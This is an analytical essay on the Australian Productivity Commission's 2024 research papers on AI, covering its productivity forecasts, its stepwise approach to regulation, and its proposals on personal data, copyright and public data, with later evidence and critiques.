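# The Australian Productivity Commission's 2024 papers on AI: productivity, regulation and data

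## What the Commission published and why it expects AI to raise productivity

The Productivity Commission's *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024) is a set of three short research papers on how Australian governments should respond to artificial intelligence (AI). The Commission is the Australian Government's independent research and advisory body on economic, social and environmental questions. It released the papers, dated January 2024, on 1 February 2024. Commissioner Stephen King, an economist, worked on them with six colleagues. The papers followed the government's January 2024 interim response to its consultation on safe and responsible AI, in which the government promised to look for ways to maximise the technology's benefits.

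In the first paper, *AI uptake, productivity, and the role of government* (2024), the Commission argues that businesses will mostly develop and adopt AI without direct government help. In the paper on regulation, it advises governments to apply and explain existing law, and to fill gaps step by step, before writing laws specific to AI. In the last paper, on data, it calls for more public confidence in data sharing and clear rules on copying material to train AI models.

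The papers are not binding. The Commission says in *Inquiries, research and advice requested by government* that governments "are not obliged to follow our advice". The *Productivity Commission Act 1998* requires the responsible minister to table the Commission's inquiry reports in Parliament within 25 sitting days, but this rule does not cover research papers, and it does not require a reply even to inquiry reports. The Act also requires the Commission to have regard to raising productivity, and to reducing the regulation of industry where that is consistent with the government's social and economic goals, so a preference for light regulation is partly built into its job.

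### How AI could raise output per hour

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. A business can raise it by giving each worker more equipment or software, which economists call capital deepening, or by producing more with the same combination of workers and equipment, which raises multifactor productivity. The Commission expects AI to raise labour productivity in both ways. A firm that automates a process ends up with more technology relative to labour. In an office where every worker already has a computer, better software may let each worker produce more without changing the ratio of computers to workers. AI could also speed up research, bringing forward innovations that raise productivity later.

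AI's potential to raise productivity matters most in services, because they account for 80 per cent of Australia's GDP and 90 per cent of its workforce, and their productivity has grown slowly. Earlier automation did not affect much of this work, but generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, can do some of it, such as giving students individual feedback. The Commission saw particular room for improvement in healthcare, education, disability support and aged care.

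The forecast concerns AI that businesses could already use. A footnote excludes artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work, because nobody had yet developed it.

The evidence available in early 2024 came mostly from single tasks. Call-centre workers with AI tools became 14 per cent more productive. Programmers wrote code up to twice as fast, according to GitHub's research on its own coding assistant. Writers finished professional tasks significantly faster, and the least experienced workers often gained the most. There was much less evidence from whole firms. Firms that used AI tended to be more productive, but the Commission found little proof that AI was the cause, since productive firms may be more likely to adopt it.

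The Commission expects AI to raise productivity even though the statistics do not yet show gains, because new technologies take time to pay off. To get much out of one, a firm has to train staff, redesign its processes and give managers time to learn. With some past technologies, these changes cost many times as much as the hardware and software. Statisticians can count the money and hours a firm spends on them, but they largely miss the result, because a better way of organising work is hard to measure. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, then rises when the reorganised firm starts to produce more. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

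Electrification took about two decades to produce visible gains in industrial productivity. Computers were quicker, and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that computerisation contributed two to five times as much to output over three to seven years as it did in the short run.

This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because one would expect flat productivity both early in a real transformation and if AI had little effect.

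### Two routes to adoption

The Commission thought that many firms were already using AI without having decided to. When their accounting software, advertising platform or bank adds an AI feature, they benefit at little or no extra cost. Each business gains a little, and the total across the economy could be substantial, though difficult to attribute to AI. Large suppliers also manage some of the risk for small customers, because they have reputations to protect and foreign regulators to satisfy. The Commission saw little need for governments to encourage this passive adoption.

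A firm can instead rebuild its core business around AI, which could bring larger gains but costs more, takes longer to produce returns and may fail. Progress depends on good data, digital skills, competition, funding and each industry's rules. It also depends on how much harm an error would do, so parts of healthcare are likely to move more slowly than marketing. In the short term, the Commission expected most firms to use AI as a "co-pilot" that helps a person decide.

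In the media release, King said that "to get the big productivity dividends we need business to transform core systems". The claim that businesses will adopt AI without help is therefore strongest for passive adoption, which brings each firm the smallest gain. The larger gains depend on conditions that governments partly control.

Nobody could say with much confidence how many Australian businesses were using AI in 2024. The Commission quoted estimates of 1 per cent from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, 24 per cent from IBM, 44 per cent from the national science agency CSIRO and 72 per cent from a small survey by the technology company Datacom. It pointed to differences in sample size and in what respondents understood by "using AI". Many owners did not know that their ordinary software contained AI. Respondents' differing understanding is the more convincing explanation. The Commission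 suggested that a very large sample might exaggerate differences, but a larger sample should normally make an estimate of adoption more precise. Timing probably matters too, since the 1 per cent figure describes 2021–22, before ChatGPT existed.

The official figure has since risen sharply, to 12 per cent of businesses in 2024–25, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Characteristics of Australian Business* (2026). The bureau's media release, *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25*, reports that 35 per cent of large businesses, 22 per cent of medium-sized ones and about 11 per cent of small and micro businesses used AI. The bureau surveyed nearly 7,000 firms between October 2025 and February 2026. The overall figure is close to that for small firms because there are so many of them, and the share of Australians who work for a business that uses AI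 is probably much higher.

Other surveys still produce very different figures. In April NAB (2026), a large Australian bank, reported that 42 per cent of small and medium-sized businesses were using AI, and in July NAB (2026) reported 40 per cent. The wording of the questions may explain some of the gap. The Australian Bureau of Statistics gives businesses a list of technologies and asks which ones they use, but not how much. An owner whose accounting package runs AI in the background could easily leave AI unticked. The official count is therefore a poor test of the Commission's claim about passive adoption, and it cannot show how many firms have redesigned their work. One modest sign of deeper use comes from *AI adoption insights*, the government's tracker of small and medium-sized businesses. It found for December 2025 to February 2026 that limited, one-off use was declining among adopters,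 while use across several parts of a business had reached a seven-month high.

### Why the Commission doubted the case for sponsoring an AI industry

The AI value chain runs from computer chips and cloud services, through the training of general-purpose models, to finished applications. Developers can adapt a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, to many uses. Building one takes immense amounts of data and computing power, and only a handful of companies could do it when the Commission was writing. Cloud services were also concentrated, with three companies taking almost two-thirds of cloud infrastructure revenue. The Commission doubted that Australian policy could change this.

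The Commission saw better prospects further along the chain. Australian firms could train models on smaller, high-quality datasets, adapt general-purpose models using local data, or simply become good at using what others had built. It thought "activist government 'sponsorship'" of parts of the chain was unlikely to bring lasting productivity benefits, because governments have little power to choose where a country's comparative advantage lies.

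Supporters of a domestic industry replied that people who learn to build AI systems in Australia can help other Australian firms use them, so the benefits of public support would spread beyond the companies that receive it. The Commission accepted that such spillovers could be valuable, but expected them to come from the large international technology firms already operating in the country.

I think this is the weakest part of the paper.

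The Commission's evidence on the role of US technology firms is an Accenture report commissioned by Microsoft Australia and LinkedIn. The Commission also notes that leading AI companies can protect their position by restricting access to their data and using non-compete clauses to keep staff. Both practices would slow the spread of know-how that the Commission expects from these companies. Whether subsidies would work better is therefore a more open question than the Commission's conclusion implies, though this does not show that they would. The Commission also excluded the national security risks of relying on foreign suppliers from its scope, so its case against sponsorship is only about productivity.

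It preferred five other levers, chosen to help the 98 per cent of firms that are not at the technological frontier:

- **Trust.** Governments can support guidelines and monitoring that help customers judge AI products. The Commission wanted trust to follow from proven reliability, and noted that mistrust can be rational when businesses do not bear the full cost of their mistakes.
- **Government's own use of AI.** Public agencies can write transparency or audit requirements into their contracts, and can test uses that businesses might copy. They can also do damage, as they did with Robodebt, an automated scheme that pursued welfare recipients for inaccurate debts and broke the law.
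- **Regulatory certainty.** Regulators can explain how existing law applies to AI.
- **Skills and infrastructure.** The Commission favoured better digital literacy, easier skilled migration and better regional internet connections.
- **Data.** Governments can set clear terms for access to data, starting with their own.

### The forecast against later evidence

The Commission did not estimate AI's contribution to productivity in the 2024 paper. It published an estimate in December 2025 in *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the report of an inquiry that King conducted with Commissioner Julie Abramson. The Commission considers it likely that AI will raise multifactor productivity by more than 2.3 per cent in total over the next decade. That would raise labour productivity by about 4.3 per cent over the decade, or roughly 0.4 per cent a year, and add about A$116 billion to GDP over the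 same period.

The Commission started from a much lower estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu and changed two of its assumptions. Both calculations use a result known as Hulten's theorem:

total multifactor productivity gain = share of economic activity affected × average gain in that activity

| Step | Acemoglu | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 70% |
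| Share of economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Labour saving in affected tasks | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| Multifactor gain in affected tasks | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Total multifactor gain over a decade | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Acemoglu's 23 per cent comes from a study of how many computer vision tasks a single firm could profitably automate at 2022 computing prices. The Commission replied that computing costs are falling quickly and that most firms can buy a ready-made tool. It assumed that AI would be profitable in 50 per cent of tasks that need a custom system and 90 per cent of tasks suited to a ready-made product, then took the average.

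The Commission's other change was to assume that half of all uses of AI save capital as well as labour. A programmer who works faster, for example, also needs less office space and computer time for each piece of work. Acemoglu assumed that AI saves only labour, so he multiplied the labour saving by labour's share of income. The Commission then divided its 2.3 per cent multifactor productivity gain by labour's 53 per cent share of income to get the gain in labour productivity.

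Most of the difference comes from the adoption assumption, which triples the share of the economy affected. With that change alone, the total would be about 1.6 per cent. The even splits between custom and ready-made systems, and between uses that save only labour and uses that also save capital, are assumptions too. The result may also be too low, because most of the task studies tested older models and the calculation leaves out new products and faster scientific progress. Estimates in the other studies the Commission reviewed range from 0.5 to 13 per cent.

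The A$116 billion is also an estimate of what AI might contribute, whatever governments do. The Commission said it could not directly estimate the effect of its proposed AI reforms, so the figure does not measure what Australia would lose by rejecting them.

The national statistics so far show no clear effect from AI. Multifactor productivity fell by 0.5 per cent in 2024–25, according to the Productivity Commission's *Annual productivity bulletin 2026* (2026). GDP per hour worked also fell by 0.5 per cent that year, then rose by 0.5 per cent in 2025–26, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian System of National Accounts, 2025-26 financial year* (2026). The Bureau's *Australian National Accounts* (2026) shows GDP per hour worked growing by 0.9 per cent in the three months to September 2026 and by 0.6 per cent over the year.

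A contribution of 0.4 per cent a year would be hard to detect in these figures. Labour productivity fell by 3.6 per cent in 2022–23 alone, for reasons that had a much larger effect than AI plausibly could. The sector figures are less encouraging for the Commission's hopes about public services. In 2025–26 output per hour rose by 0.9 per cent in the market sector but fell by 0.2 per cent in the non-market sector, which covers public administration, education and health. Robson (2026) reported in *Productivity update* that non-market productivity in the June quarter was below its level of March 2007. Official statistics tend to miss improvements in quality, so AI may be helping in hospitals and schools in ways that the statistics do not record.

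## How the Commission would decide whether AI needs new rules

The Productivity Commission identified regulatory certainty as one way to help businesses adopt AI. The second of its 2024 papers, *The challenges of regulating AI*, explains step by step how governments should provide this certainty. Three weeks after the papers came out, King (2024) called demands for AI-specific regulation "largely misguided" in *The right approach to AI regulation*.

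### The steps in order

The Commission would have governments work through these steps:

1. Identify how people already use the technology, or are likely to use it in the immediate future.
2. Ask whether that use raises the risk of serious harm above what it would be without the AI.
3. Find out who can control the risk. It could be the developer of a model, a firm that adapts it, the business that deploys it or the end user.
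4. Check whether existing law, and the regulators who enforce it, already deal with the risk.
5. If they do not, clarify the law, enforce it better or amend it.
6. Consider a new rule only if that fails, and adopt it only if the benefits exceed the costs.

Any new rule should be technology-neutral where possible, targeting an outcome or a kind of conduct whatever technology is involved. Governments should make AI-specific rules only as a last resort, and should review them at a set interval, perhaps every five years, to decide whether to renew or remove them.

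The third step may lead to rules for several groups. With cars, manufacturers have to meet design standards, while drivers need licences and must obey the road rules. The Commission expects that responsibility for AI will need to be divided similarly, because users have little control over a model's quality but a lot over where they use it.

### Harm compared with what?

The Commission uses "risk" to mean both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Autocomplete often gets words wrong, but these mistakes do almost no harm. Software that drives a bus could make far fewer mistakes and still be much riskier.

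The Commission compares this risk with the harm that would occur if nobody used the AI. It would compare a diagnostic tool with a GP working without one, not with perfect diagnosis. This comparison matters most where the alternative is poor. Parts of rural Australia, for example, have long been short of health workers, and a tool that makes some mistakes may still be safer than the care patients there have now.

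An example with purely illustrative numbers shows how a safety rule can backfire. A doctor working alone misses 10 cases of a disease in every 100, and 6 with an AI tool. A compulsory testing rule would improve the tool, so that doctors who use it miss only 5. But the rule also keeps the tool out of some clinics, where doctors go back to missing 10. If *x* is the share of clinics that lose the tool, and every clinic sees the same number of patients:

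average misses with the rule = 5(1 − *x*) + 10*x* = 5 + 5*x*

Without the rule the average is 6, so the rule helps only if *x* is below 0.2, meaning that fewer than one clinic in five drops the tool. Under the rule, clinics that keep the tool catch one more case per 100, while those that drop it catch four fewer. The threshold would be lower still if compliance costs were counted, or if the rule mainly kept the tool out of the clinics where it helps most.

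A regulator will rarely know these numbers in advance, and choosing the counterfactual also takes judgement. The Commission would compare self-driving software with "a safe, licensed, human driver". This test is stricter than the Commission's own principle requires, because some real drivers are drunk or exhausted. In rural healthcare, the Commission accepts that the best answer may be to fill vacancies with qualified staff over time. If the tool reduces the pressure on governments to do that, today's understaffed clinic is the wrong comparison for the long run.

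The comparison also has to include people who never chose to use the AI. The Commission wants regulators to concentrate on market failures and leave alone risks that businesses and their customers have accepted, but victims of AI-assisted scams have not accepted the risk. Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) made this point for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney in *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, a response to the Commission's 2025 interim report on data and digital technology. The interim report estimated the dollar value of AI's benefits but did not estimate the cost of its harms.

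Their own calculation suggests that AI could add about A$500 million a year to scam losses. This estimate is weak because they attribute a rise in losses of more than 25 per cent in early 2025 to AI, although losses had fallen by almost 26 per cent the year before, when AI was also spreading. The objection that the Commission left out costs is still fair.

### The tired truck driver

The Commission gives one example where it thinks existing law makes an AI rule unnecessary. European material on the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI according to risk, had raised the possibility of inaudible AI-generated sounds that encourage truck drivers to drive for too long. The Commission replied that Australia already limits driving hours, so this use of AI would be illegal.

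That doesn't follow. The National Heavy Vehicle Regulator's (NHVR's) standard limits allow a solo truck driver to work up to 12 hours in any 24, but a driver who slept badly can be dangerously tired after six. If the signal kept that driver on the road for another three hours, nobody would have broken the 12-hour limit. The hours limits apply only to vehicles over 12 tonnes, according to NHVR's *Heavy Vehicle National Law (HVNL) Implementation*, and the national law does not apply in Western Australia or the Northern Territory.

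Another part of the law works better. The State of Queensland's *Heavy Vehicle National Law (Queensland)* (2026) bans driving a heavy vehicle while impaired by fatigue, and a court may find a driver impaired even if they kept to the hours limits. Businesses in the truck's "chain of responsibility", such as the driver's employer, must do what is reasonably practicable to avoid causing or encouraging a breach. A trucking company that installed the device to keep tired drivers going would probably breach that duty.

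The ban on driving while fatigued already existed when the Commission wrote its papers. Amendments that took effect on 1 August 2026 (NHVR, *A new era of regulation*, 2026) added a ban on driving while unfit for other reasons. The combined duty covers all vehicles over 4.5 tonnes (NHVR, *Unfit to Drive*).

The law is harder to apply to the company that sells the device. Under the Queensland text, nobody may "ask, direct or require" a driver to drive while fatigued, but playing an inaudible sound is not obviously any of these. The law also forbids contracts that a person knows, or ought to know, would encourage fatigued driving. Selling the device to a trucking company could break that rule, which has a listed maximum penalty of A$20,000.

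The European ban is more direct. Under the European Commission's *Recital 29*, it covers both placing a manipulative system on the market and using one, if significant harm is likely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it applies even if nobody intended to manipulate.

The Commission's conclusion is therefore mostly right, but for the wrong reason. A better argument for technology-neutral law is that the duty aimed at the outcome, fatigued driving, covers most of the harm that the fixed limit on hours misses. The Commission's third step still produces an awkward result, because the driver would be the first to break the law despite being unable to hear the signal and having the least control over it.

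The Center for Data Innovation (2022), a think tank, made a similar argument in Europe, pointing out that EU law already banned subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising and regulated manipulative design online. Neither rule would clearly cover a sound in the cab of a truck, though it is easy to assume that an existing law on a related subject does.

### Old harms on a new scale

The Commission starts with existing law because it thinks many of AI's harms are "old wine in new bottles", meaning that earlier technologies caused them too and the law already deals with them adequately. Misleading a customer is illegal whether a salesperson or a chatbot does it, and the laws on discrimination and negligence apply to AI as they do to other tools.

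Davis and colleagues dispute both the claim that the harms are familiar and the claim that the law copes with them. They argue that AI can amplify old risks, such as cyberattacks, and spread others into new settings, as when biased software screens job applicants. It may also create new risks, such as a widespread loss of skills among people who rely too heavily on language models.

The Commission accepts that AI could do illegal harm faster, or on a scale that is hard to stop, and that it may make some laws difficult to enforce. The ban on competitors agreeing to fix prices, which the Commission uses as an example of a technology-neutral law, may itself have a gap. In a footnote, the Commission mentions an international debate about whether the legal definitions cover price fixing through an algorithm. It argues that gaps like this call for better enforcement or an amendment to existing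 law before anyone drafts a new one.

Robodebt shows that existing law does not always prevent the harms it prohibits. Davis and colleagues note that the government expected the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and that payouts to the people affected came to A$2.4 billion. The scheme used a crude algorithm, not AI, but existing law applied to it and led to compensation only after the damage was done.

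The AI-assisted cyberattacks of late 2026 are a more recent test. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

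This supports the claim that the harms are familiar. Hacking is already a crime, and a separate offence of hacking with AI would probably add little. But it weakens the claim that existing law copes, because the attacks increased anyway. Even well-drafted Australian law does little to deter attackers overseas. Those who run the systems under attack are often best placed to reduce the risk. The Commission's steps could lead a government to strengthen their existing security duties, an option it would miss if it stopped at the conclusion that the harms are familiar.

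### Tested law and the regulators who apply it

The Commission admits that waiting for courts to apply existing law to AI is slow and uncertain. But it argues that courts will have to interpret new legislation too, so a new law will often create more uncertainty than rules judges have already tested. In the meantime, regulators can publish guidance and bring test cases, although test cases may be expensive for the parties.

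However, courts have tested existing law on the facts of earlier cases. They may have settled what negligence means for a doctor, but not how to divide the blame among the company that trained an AI model, the firm that adapted it and the clinic that used it. On such questions, existing law may be nearly as uncertain as a new statute.

Brennan, Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework*, compared permissive, AI-specific and technology-neutral approaches to regulation. The group came from the Human Technology Institute and the e61 Institute, an economic research body. Like the Commission, they preferred technology-neutral law, but they thought it would give firms certainty only if regulators had enough resources, issued guidance early and interpreted the law consistently.

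Brennan and colleagues were also more worried about the risks of doing too little. Without clear liability, they argue, developers and users are unlikely to curb AI's wider social harms. State governments may also fill the gap with their own rules, as New South Wales and Victoria were starting to do for workplace surveillance. Firms that cannot predict the rules have a reason to postpone investments they cannot reverse. This last point draws on research into economic uncertainty in general, and the group did not measure how any of the three approaches had affected investment in AI.

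Davis and colleagues would add a framework law for high-risk AI. It would set common definitions and a standard way of assessing risk, and other laws could depart from these where necessary. This could settle some questions once instead of separately in each field. The Commission worries that economy-wide rules would complicate regulation where a specialist regulator already exists. For example, the Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates medical software and could keep doing so when the software contains AI.

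Both routes depend on capable regulators, and the Commission acknowledges concerns around the world that regulators generally lack the technical skills to deal with AI. Regulators without those skills may misjudge new risks, impose needless costs or come to depend on the firms they oversee. The Commission wants regulators to recruit specialists. It also suggests regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products on real customers under temporary relief from some rules while regulators watch. But sandboxes require the same scarce expertise, and a sandbox that admits only a few firms may give them an advantage over rivals.

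The Commission does not expect industry to make up for gaps in the rules on its own. Businesses told it that fear of losing customers' trust had stopped them from using AI in some riskier ways. The Commission expects this restraint to weaken as AI becomes common and newer firms try to take business from established ones. Insurers may refuse to cover unsafe products, but that will not protect everyone. The Commission calls voluntary codes "a weak form of regulation" and warns that established firms can use them to delay binding rules.

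An organisation's internal checks can also fall behind its use of AI. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of the Australian Taxation Office, which had 43 AI models in use and had not completed data ethics assessments for 74 per cent of them.

### Rules that date, and rules written too early

The Commission says AI-specific rules "will quickly become obsolete", and developers may redesign their products to fall outside a legal definition. Brennan and colleagues share the concern about detailed rules. These are good arguments against laws that name a particular technique or type of model, but weaker ones against AI laws that target outcomes.

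The European ban on manipulation applies only to AI, but it depends largely on what the system does to people's behaviour. The proposal originally covered "subliminal techniques", and lawmakers widened it to include manipulative and deceptive ones before passing it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The first draft was too narrow, much as the Commission would have predicted, but lawmakers were able to fix it without giving up on an AI-specific rule.

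The line between technology-neutral and technology-specific rules is also less clear than the Commission suggests. It says technology-neutral rules could target "automation of high-risk decisions without human oversight", but a law against that would look a lot like an AI law. If King is right that technology-specific rules will be obsolete "in a few years' time", five years is also a long time to leave them in place before a review.

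The Commission is even more wary of regulating general-purpose models before harm appears. It argues that many of their uses are still unknown, so early rules will either miss the real harms or have more drawbacks than benefits. They may also discourage investment and create vested interests that exploit the regulation. The Commission wants governments to wait to see which uses develop. King likewise opposes regulating the "AI-engine" and calls proposals to ban open-source AI "wrong headed".

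Davis and colleagues want swift action on AI-specific risks "rather than waiting for problems to crystallise". Whether waiting is acceptable depends largely on the harm. If a faulty product overcharges its customers, a regulator can order refunds, so waiting does fairly little damage. But no one can reverse a death or recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. The Commission comes close to accepting this distinction when it suggests that negligence and consumer law may be enough for harms that are reversible and that money can compensate, but it does not propose a separate test for other harms.

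The first step in the Commission's process allows governments to look ahead, but mainly by considering developers' stated intentions and experience overseas. People who plan to misuse a model don't state their intentions, and governments can't learn from experience overseas if the harm occurs everywhere at once.

The Commission's proposal for stress tests is a better answer. Financial regulators already test whether banks could withstand severe but plausible shocks. The Commission suggests similar tests for AI in large networked systems, and for general AI technologies that have a small chance of doing serious harm to society. It cites research in which AI tools for diagnostic imaging became less accurate on data from outside their training set. Such tests can find rare failures before anyone gets hurt. But they fit poorly with the advice to be patient, because a regulator who finds a dangerous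 fault in a general-purpose model will need some power to act on it.

### Would developers bypass Australia?

The Commission also argues that Australia is likely to be a "regulation taker" because its market is small. The country imports much of its AI, and local developers want foreign customers, so foreign and local developers will both build products to suit the rules of larger markets. Stricter or unusual Australian rules could lead developers to sell elsewhere, while looser ones would change little. King, who calls the country a "market minnow", prefers mutual recognition, under which a tool that meets EU standards, for example, could count as meeting Australian ones.

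This argument applies mainly to rules about how developers design their products. A rule about how an Australian hospital or employer uses AI need not require a special Australian model, so it gives developers much less reason to leave. The Commission gives no example of a developer that bypassed Australia because of a local AI rule, so it is hard to judge how large the danger is.

Davis and colleagues object that the United States and the EU are moving in different directions, and that Australians cannot assume protections imposed elsewhere will benefit them. Events in 2026 partly support their objection. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until then, an Australian employer that buys a European recruitment tool cannot assume those duties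 have made it safer.

General-purpose models are different. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate them, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. Australians benefit if a developer fixes a fault in a model it sells worldwide. But they have no say in what European officials investigate, and a developer could release the safer version only in Europe. A company that sells only to Australians may not have to meet the European rules.

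For now, overseas rules can give Australia the most protection on general-purpose models, which the Commission was most reluctant to regulate. They offer much less protection in specific high-risk uses, where the Commission wanted governments to concentrate, and mutual recognition will not help much there until the European duties begin to apply.

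## What the Commission proposed for personal data, copyright and public data

Australia has little influence over how overseas companies build AI models, but it makes the rules for data held in Australia. *AI raises the stakes for data policy*, the last of the Productivity Commission's 2024 papers, deals with these rules. Its starting point is that data, unusually, can be used by any number of people at once, and each extra user can add to its value to society. But whoever holds the data can shut others out, and often has a reason to, because a dataset may be worth less to a business once its rivals have it. The Commission thinks this is the main reason data is underused.

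AI makes underusing data a bigger loss, because it can find value in text, audio and video that were not used before. Still, the Commission admits that developers will keep building models overseas with or without Australian data, and that Australians will benefit from them. Local data is more important for adapting AI to Australian needs and for uses such as medical diagnosis, where the accuracy of data can matter more than the amount.

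In discussing how much data AI needs, the paper wrongly gives the size of ChatGPT's training data as "100 trillion parameters". Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, so their count measures the model's size. Developers usually measure training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. None of the paper's recommendations depends on the figure.

### Personal data and the limits of consent

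The *Privacy Act 1988* requires consent only for some uses of personal information, including the collection of sensitive data such as face scans. People can give this consent without saying anything. At a stadium with facial recognition, a spectator who stays after passing a sign about it may have consented without knowing it. The Commission suggests offering areas without facial recognition, so that people have a real choice, but accepts that this will not always be feasible. If a stadium scans faces to find people it has banned, for example, those people could sit in the unscanned area.

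Another weakness of consent is that people give it once, while the uses of their data and the risks keep changing. Refusals can also affect other people. If many patients keep their records out of medical research, the resulting models may be biased.

The Commission therefore puts more weight on preventing misuse than on restricting sharing. It expects people to share more data if they trust the law to protect them from scams, identity theft and discrimination. As with other AI harms, it would add new limits only where existing law is inadequate. It cites a survey in which more than 75 per cent of Australians said they would share health information to advance medical research. People may feel differently about sharing it with a company that wants to sell them something.

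Trust also depends on enforcement. Regulators rely heavily on complaints to enforce discrimination law, but a job applicant rejected by biased software may never find out why. The Commission suggests that regulators such as the Australian Human Rights Commission could examine how AI models work or test their results without waiting for a complaint. Regulators would need more technical skill and possibly new powers to do this. This is one of the paper's best ideas, because testing results can reveal a pattern that no single applicant could see.

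The Commission is more doubtful about a right to have personal data erased, which the government accepted in principle in 2023. It argues that AI's use of data is closer to reading than to storing, so a company may be unable to remove one person's information from a trained model. Researchers have developed methods of "approximate deletion" for some models, but deletion gets harder as models become more complex.

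The comparison with reading has limits. The same paper describes a lawsuit in which *The New York Times* alleges that OpenAI's models reproduced long passages of its articles word for word. A company can also delete a record from its training dataset before training the next model, even if it cannot remove the record from the current one.

In its December 2025 inquiry report, the Productivity Commission found that privacy rules can turn consent into a "tick box" exercise, and recommended a general duty to handle personal information fairly and reasonably. Relevant factors would include proportionality, necessity and transparency, and the duty would eventually replace the existing privacy principles. A stadium would then have to show that scanning every face was proportionate, even if it had put up signs about the scanning. The duty is less predictable than a checklist, and the Commission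 relies on guidance, industry codes and a properly funded privacy regulator to make it clear enough for businesses.

### Copyright and the training of AI

Developers have to copy works, at least temporarily, to train a model on them. In 2024 the Commission thought it unclear how far Australian law allowed this. The *Copyright Act 1968* has no exception for text and data mining, the use of software to analyse large amounts of material. Its "fair dealing" exceptions may allow some mining, especially for non-profit research, but they generally cover only a reasonable portion of a work, and training may require all of it. Another exception covers temporary copies made in a technical process, but the Australian Law Reform Commission had thought it unlikely to apply to text mining.

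By December 2025 the Commission said more definitely that developers need a licence to train on protected works in Australia. But most training takes place overseas, where Australian copyright law does not apply.

Other countries had taken different approaches when the Commission wrote its 2024 paper:

| Place | Position in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| United States | "Fair use" allows some copying that transforms the original, but courts had not settled whether it covers AI training |
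| European Union | One exception for scientific research, and a broader one that copyright holders can opt out of |
| Japan | A broad exception for "non-enjoyment" uses, such as copying a work to analyse it and not to read or watch it |
| United Kingdom | An exception for non-commercial uses only, after the government dropped a plan to add commercial ones in 2023 |

The Commission wanted clear arrangements that would make data mining easier for commercial and non-commercial purposes. Without them, developers have to identify a huge number of copyright owners and deal with different terms from each. They may also use older or biased material because it is cheaper. But the Commission did not choose a model for Australia. It said that the most liberal laws might not suit the country, and that a copyright exception was not the only way to improve access.

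The Commission gave little evidence for the benefits. The paper's summary says that clear arrangements "could be" a major boost to AI development in Australia, while the main text says they "would be". Neither gives an estimate. A footnote says that none of 84 randomised trials of AI in healthcare took place in Australia, but this is weak evidence about the effect of copyright, since trials also depend on funding and willing hospitals.

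The Commission itself was more cautious by December 2025. It said most of AI's economic benefits would come from using models, not training them locally, and that developers also consider electricity prices and the supply of skilled workers when choosing locations. It found no economic modelling of a copyright change in Australia. A British study had estimated that a commercial exception would raise investment in related activities by £0.8–1.8 billion, which the Commission called very modest for an economy the size of Britain's.

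### The creators' objection

Creators object that models trained on their work can produce competing material while they receive no payment, which reduces their incentive to create new work. Another concern is that models may imitate Indigenous art in culturally harmful ways. The Commission accepted that generative AI raises harder questions than data mining for research or for products that do not compete with the original works.

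The Commission replied that Australians will use imported models anyway, many of them trained on copyrighted works under exceptions in foreign law. If those models threaten the creative industries, they will do so whether or not anyone trains models on Australian data.

This argument is right about competition, because an Australian law cannot stop a model trained in California from writing advertising copy in Sydney. But it does not address the complaint about permission and payment. It also weakens the case for an exception, because Australia would lose little by refusing one if imported models bring most of the benefits. The remaining, narrower dispute is over how much training Australia could attract, and on what terms.

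### From a proposed exception to "wait and monitor"

In 2014 the Australian Law Reform Commission had already recommended a general fair use exception to copyright or, failing that, a new fair dealing exception, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Australia’s Productivity Commission proposes fair dealing for text and data mining*. MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI* reports that the Productivity Commission had also recommended fair use, partly because it would allow text and data mining.

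In its interim report of August 2025, the Commission asked whether Australia should add a fair dealing exception for text and data mining. It also raised other options, such as easier licensing through collecting societies, which negotiate and collect fees for many creators at once. Groups with money at stake disagreed about the exception. The Copyright Agency, a collecting society, argued in its *Response to Productivity Commission interim report* (2025) that AI developers did not need an exception, and that one would harm both creative industries and AI, which relies on new, high-quality content. Scott Farquhar, chair of the Tech Council of Australia, called the country's copyright law a barrier to training or hosting models there.

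On 26 October 2025 Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled out a copyright exception. According to Mallesons' *Creators first?* (2025), the government's Copyright and AI Reference Group would look at paid collective licensing instead, as well as the status of AI-generated material and a cheaper forum for small claims.

In the final report, released in December, the Commission called any change to copyright law premature. It advised the government to spend three years monitoring licensing of material on the open web, creators' income from royalties, and how overseas courts limit copyright exceptions. If problems remained, an independent review could then consider changing the law. The government had already ruled out an exception, so it is hard to know how far the evidence alone persuaded the Commission to wait.

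The Commission's main argument for waiting was that the difficulty of licensing depends on the material. A developer can buy rights to books, music or news from a few large owners, as OpenAI did from News Corp, and the Commission wanted governments to leave these markets alone. Licensing the open web is much harder because it has perhaps 200 million active websites, many with owners who are difficult to identify, and each page is worth so little to a developer that finding its owner can cost more than the licence. Yet Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, estimates that such archives provide 70–90 per cent of the training tokens for many language models.

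According to *Watchdog backs copyright licensing for Australian AI* (Lagonsin, 2026), the music rights organisation APRA AMCOS took the report as support for licensing. That reading is fair for music, but the Commission did not know whether a licensing market would ever develop for the open web.

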